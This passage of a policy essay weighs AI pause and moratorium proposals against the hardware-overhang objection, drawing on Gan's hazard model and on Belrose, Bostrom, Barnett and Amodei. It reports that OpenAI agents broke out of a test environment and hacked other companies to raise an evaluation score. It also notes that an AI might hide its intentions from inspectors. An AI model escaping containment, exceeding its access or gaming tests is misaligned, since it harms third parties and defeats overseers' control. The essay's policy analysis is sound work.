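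The bill also forbids exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, so American companies couldn't send their surplus chips there. But it doesn't restrict chip production, algorithmic research or training runs. Developers could keep building better models in their existing data centres, so a jump at the end would come mainly from new hardware.

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Its prospects improved after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference on 17 November at which current and newly elected members called for Congress to pass it. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules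 Committee.

Two Republican senators have also supported moratoriums. Josh Hawley of Missouri called for one in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), and Roger Marshall of Kansas has said he would support local ones. Newsweek also quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who calls a national ban "a blunt and economically costly response" and warns that many politicians who want data centres to pay their own costs would not vote to stop construction. A narrower bill from August, reported in TechRadar's *‘Our corrupt, AI-addicted President cannot be allowed to sacrifice our federal lands’*, would permanently ban AI data centres on federal land.

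The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes the proposed national ban as potentially "draconian". It argues that a ban would slow AI research but also stop people from using new computing power to solve other problems, including those in safety. It also fears that the United States would lose ground to its rivals and have less influence in negotiations over AI risks. IFP would rather create special zones where communities could agree to accept data centres in return for guaranteed benefits, and where developers would pay for the power and grid connections they need. If automated research became dangerous, IFP would want compute moved from that research to safety work and to serving customers.

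IFP's objection about rivals depends on how quickly they could catch up. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. If the American stock stopped growing and China's grew 2.6× a year, China would catch up in about two and a half years. It would probably take longer, because China's own chip industry is small and the bill would cut off some of its imports. A short American freeze would therefore not give up the hardware lead, but a long one might, and an indefinite moratorium with many unrelated conditions could easily become long.

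### Would ending a production halt cause its own surge?

After a training pause, developers may already own the extra chips, but after a production halt, somebody still has to make them.

How quickly AI chip production recovers after a halt depends mainly on what happened to the factories. Knaan Harpaz notes that a leading chip factory costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that decisions about new factories affect chip supply over the next decade, but not before 2028. If governments had dismantled the factories, the stock of AI chips would therefore hardly grow for several years after the halt ended. If the factories had made chips for phones and other products during the halt, they could return to AI chips much sooner.

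Better designs could then make the recovery faster than normal growth. A year of sales at the current pace adds about 90% to the stock. If designs kept improving at the recent rate during a five-year halt, the same spending afterward would add 7.3 times as much.

| During a five-year halt | Stock one year after it ends, compared with the frozen stock |
|---|---|
| Governments dismantle the factories | About the same |
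| Factories survive, designs don't improve | 1.9× |
| Factories survive, designs improve at half speed | 3.4× |
| Factories survive, designs improve at full speed | 7.6× |

The last row is probably too high, because engineers learn a lot from manufacturing and chip companies would have less money for research. Even so, a 7.6-fold increase in training compute equals only about seven months of ordinary progress on Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* scale, and it would arrive over a year instead of all at once. Without a halt, the stock could have grown 98-fold in the same five years. A halt would therefore greatly reduce the hardware jump, although the recovery might be faster than the industry's usual growth.

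Governments could slow the recovery further by limiting how many chips factories make each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes production quotas, along with chip registries and technical limits built into the hardware. Knaan Harpaz answers the overhang objection by proposing to restart production in steps. Quotas would be easier to enforce than a gradually rising limit on training runs, because developers can't use chips that haven't been made.

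But an orderly restart requires every country with factories to cooperate. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join an agreement, build up its chip industry and then withdraw, which would give it a large supply of new chips for many years. Halting only AI chip production would carry some of the same risk, since a country could switch its factories back to AI chips in secret or after leaving the agreement. Dismantling the factories would make cheating much slower, but would also stop the production of advanced chips for other uses.

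## Is a delayed jump worse than no pause?

Limits on research and chip production could shrink the jump at the end of a training pause, but governments probably couldn't remove it. A jump would be dangerous because nobody would have tested the systems in between. But the pause might also make AI safer, if researchers used the time to learn how to control the next models. The overhang objection therefore succeeds only if the jump adds more danger than the extra time removes.

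### Learning from each new model

Nora Belrose's case against a pause is based on feedback loops. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they test it and fix what went wrong. With AI, this works best if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Researchers can then notice problems while they are still small and use the previous model, whose behaviour they know well, to help check the new one. After a jump, the new model might be far more capable than anything available to check it.

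Belrose also expects safety research during a pause to be poor, because researchers would have only old models to test their ideas on. Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks very little of this work helped with the language models that followed. Methods that did help, such as training on human ratings, also made models more useful. Belrose therefore doubts that safety research can do well while capability research is stopped.

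Anthropic's chief executive largely agrees about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because models were not yet capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are different, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

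In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Researchers can use existing models to investigate why the agents did this and to test whether a change in training would prevent it.

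Belrose's argument still has some force. If researchers can learn things from the models of 2026 that they could not learn from those of 2023, they will presumably learn more from the models of 2028, and a pause would delay that. A safety method developed on today's models may not work on much stronger ones. Amodei also does not measure how much safer a year or two of research would make AI.

### Would progress be gradual without a pause?

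In 2023, Sam Altman argued for moving fast to avoid a hardware overhang. He based this on a comparison of futures in which advanced AI arrives early or late and then improves slowly or quickly, and he thought early arrival followed by slow improvement was the safest.

The risk of a delayed jump is a reason to use chips as they become available, but not to make more of them, which OpenAI later set out to do. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, greater investment and a pause in software progress can each make the fastest possible takeoff much faster if advanced AI is close.

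Progress has also not stayed steady while the hardware was in constant use. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Amodei reports a drastic acceleration across the industry since roughly the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Acceleration of this kind doesn't require a stockpile of unused chips.

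The evidence for an acceleration is mixed. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. It also says that fully automating AI research might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, for example because developers run short of data. If so, a jump after a pause would be much more abrupt than anything that would have happened without the pause, as Belrose assumes. But if automated research is going to produce a sudden rise anyway, a pause might delay the jump and give people more time to prepare.

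Altman no longer relies on speed alone. According to Axios, he said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" because society might need time to protect itself against some of the new capabilities.

### Gan's estimate of what a year is worth

Gan also uses the model of catching up after a pause, in which development takes 18 months at full speed, to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The danger in any month is

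hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in the world for a month, and k is the danger of each unit of further progress. Gan calls these state hazard and step hazard, and both rise as AI becomes more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves every time S grows by 0.69. The total hazard over the whole path is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

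At full speed, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of this danger comes in the last three months, when AI moves through the upper half of its capability range. So Gan's no-pause scenario is already very abrupt.

Now suppose the developer stops capability research for the first 12 months and gives the chips to safety research, raising its share of compute from 5% to 55%. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so eleven times the share makes safety knowledge grow only 2.16 times as fast, at 0.186 a month. The new total is

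H = 0.011 + 1.386 × e^(−12 × 0.186) = 0.16

The 0.011 is the danger from the existing model during the pause. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

This version of the pause has no jump at the end, because the developer then uses a smaller share of its compute for capability research and develops AI at the original speed, a year late. Gan also considers a pause that starts six weeks later, after which the developer puts its usual half of all compute into capability research and catches up quickly. In that case the risk is 20%. The later start may account for part of the difference in risk between the two versions, so the fast catch-up adds at most about five percentage points, while the pause as a whole removes 55.

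### How much depends on the inputs

Gan's numbers are judgements, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that others put the risk much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk starts at 10%, the same pause would reduce it to about 1%.

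The assumed productivity of safety research matters more and has a weaker basis. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside risk assessments could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a one-year pause with the usual amount of safety research and no growth in compute would have the same effect. Gan then works out how productive the research must be to give that result, so the large benefit of a pause is partly assumed.

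The formula also makes the twelfth month of research on the same model as productive as the first. Belrose would expect researchers to learn less and less from an old model, so this assumption favours a pause.

The table applies Gan's formula to the 12-month pause at the start for different values of the productivity, assuming a 75% risk without the pause. The last column gives the factor by which a jump would have to multiply the danger after the restart to cancel the pause's benefit.

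| Productivity of safety research | Risk with the pause and no jump | Extra danger that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's value | 15% | 9.2× |
| Half of it | 38% | 3.0× |
| A quarter | 56% | 1.7× |
| A tenth | 68% | 1.2× |
| Zero | 76% | None, since the pause already adds risk |

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the pause would be worthwhile even if the jump were very dangerous, but if it is a tenth as productive, a modest increase in danger would make the pause harmful. People who disagree about the overhang may therefore be disagreeing about how much a year of safety research can achieve.

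Gan also tests something close to Belrose's view that researchers need stronger models. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the path, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still the very beginning. Waiting is better only if researchers also lose half of their early knowledge because old methods stop working as models advance. The best start is then a little after month nine, which reduces the risk to 27%. Starting at once reduces it to 30%, which is still most of the benefit.

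### When safety research achieves nothing

A pause is hardest to defend if nobody learns anything from the extra research. If the developer's compute also doesn't grow, it resumes after 12 months exactly where it stopped and faces all the same dangers. The pause has only added a year of exposure to the existing model, which raises Gan's 75% to about 75.7%. The increase is small because the first model on the path is not very dangerous.

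Growing compute reverses this result, because in this calculation the hardware overhang makes an otherwise useless pause slightly beneficial. The developer catches up faster after the pause, so it spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. The pause adds 0.028 to H while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, so the risk falls by almost five percentage points, to about 70%.

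Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so developing AI twice as fast doubles the danger per month but leaves the danger of each advance unchanged. Critics of a pause would reject this assumption, since the overhang objection holds that faster progress makes each advance more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

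A fairly small change in the assumptions would reverse this result. Steps account for half of the full-speed danger, or 0.693 of the 1.386, and the useless pause lowers the total by 0.173. If moving faster made each step 25% more dangerous, that reduction would disappear. No one has measured this effect, so the formula isn't enough to determine whether a jump is worse than gradual progress.

The start date also matters. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk even with growing compute, because the developer spends the year with a more dangerous model.

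### Barnett's worry that a pause might never end

Many defenders of a long pause would end it when developers can show that the next models are safe, rather than on a fixed date. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to build it safely.

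A halt of this kind has no fixed date for a jump. If it succeeds, developers restart with the safety knowledge they lacked before. Because Lifland would pause research as well as training, fewer unused methods would accumulate. But if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Developers might then have to use the accumulated chips under strong competitive pressure, before they had solved the safety problem.

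Matthew Barnett worries instead that a pause could become permanent. Everybody can foresee a jump, and it grows as the pause gets longer, so governments may become more reluctant to end the ban. They might keep extending it, or lift it so slowly that the effect is much the same. A requirement to prove safety could make this more likely. An AI might hide its intentions even from careful inspectors, and Barnett knows of no way to prove that a new system is safe. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

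Barnett's example is Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government intended it to last three months, but it became part of a programme to phase out nuclear power. A long AI pause could similarly deprive people of medical and economic benefits for decades. Barnett also expects each extra year of safety research to achieve less than the last, and enforcement to become more burdensome.

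Barnett's worry about a permanent ban and Belrose's about a sudden jump from the overhang partly exclude each other. A permanent pause causes no jump, and one that governments lift very slowly causes only small ones, so a critic can't count the full harm of both against the same pause. The worst combination would be a ban that governments extended for years because they feared a jump, and that then collapsed. The jump would be larger than after a short pause, and any safety work that depended on an orderly restart would be wasted.

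### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Nick Bostrom returned to the overhang in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) as one of many ways a pause could backfire. He warns that accumulated compute or algorithms might lead to explosive advances once a pause ended, which would be riskier than steady progress and would give the world less chance to learn from weaker AI. He also lists a pause so early that people conclude it was pointless, a national security exemption that moves development into the military, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

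Bostrom's main argument is about the cost of waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by curing diseases and ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately increases life expectancy compared with never building it as long as

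(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the very large gain in lifespan, and it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A temporary pause would sacrifice much less. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the people now alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would be worth it on this measure if it cut the chance of universal death by about one percentage point.

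When Bostrom includes safety progress in his model, the best delay is often a few years or less. It is longest when research reduces risk fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting achieves little when there is hardly any. The main exception is when the initial risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, in which case never launching is best in the model.

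These results count only the interests of people alive today. In an online version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk from an impersonal point of view, which also counts future generations. He had found in earlier work that, from that point of view, even a very long delay could be justified if it made humanity's survival more likely.

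For many settings of his model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This would let safety researchers study the system that matters, as Belrose wants, and would leave little time for chips to accumulate. But this plan assumes that developers can contain such a system while they study it. In Gan's scenario, where a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, extra time late in development stops being worthwhile around month 17, even if most of the chips go to safety research. The July break-in supports Gan's assumption that the danger starts before deployment, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

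### Pacing as a middle course

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warned that automated research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

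In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports the employees' request and points out that it is only for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later, not for an immediate slowdown. IFP finds the term "pacing" vague and proposes moving resources away from automated research only once developers cross set thresholds, so AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

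In September, Amodei went further and proposed that companies slow the growth of capabilities while continuing to train models, and let outside evaluators confirm that they were spending enough time on safety. Compared with a pause, this has two advantages that matter for the overhang. Safety researchers would keep getting slightly stronger models to study, and developers would use many of their new chips and methods as they went along. But dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner than under an effective pause.

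In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic has a commercial interest in continuing, though the slowdown he proposes would work against that interest somewhat.

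The measures he has proposed so far might gain much less time than the year or two he hopes for. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

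Anthropic's six-week delay to the pre-training of its next model would gain only two or three days by the same estimate, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This is a small example of a training pause during which research continues. The delay would create little overhang but also give safety researchers hardly any extra time.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time it would take to make the risks very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve this, and puts less emphasis on international coordination than Lifland does. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage alone without losing its lead over China. If Lifland is right, pacing within one country can reduce the risks somewhat but can't make them very small.

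Gan's model adds a reason against slowing AI progress without also changing what the chips are used for, because slower progress means more months with each dangerous model. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points. But the rule also reserves a quarter of all compute for safety. If safety research works, the rule lowers the probability by 15 to 71 points across ten sets of assumptions about that research, about as much as a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety (21 to 68 points).

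A rule that makes developers use older models for their research is less reliable. Gan's version, with a 21-month lag, changes the risk by anywhere from a 12-point increase to a 36-point reduction. It slows development mainly near the end, when the existing models are most dangerous, and moves no compute to safety. Amodei's waiting period is far shorter but works similarly, so its value would also depend on whether companies used the extra weeks for safety research.
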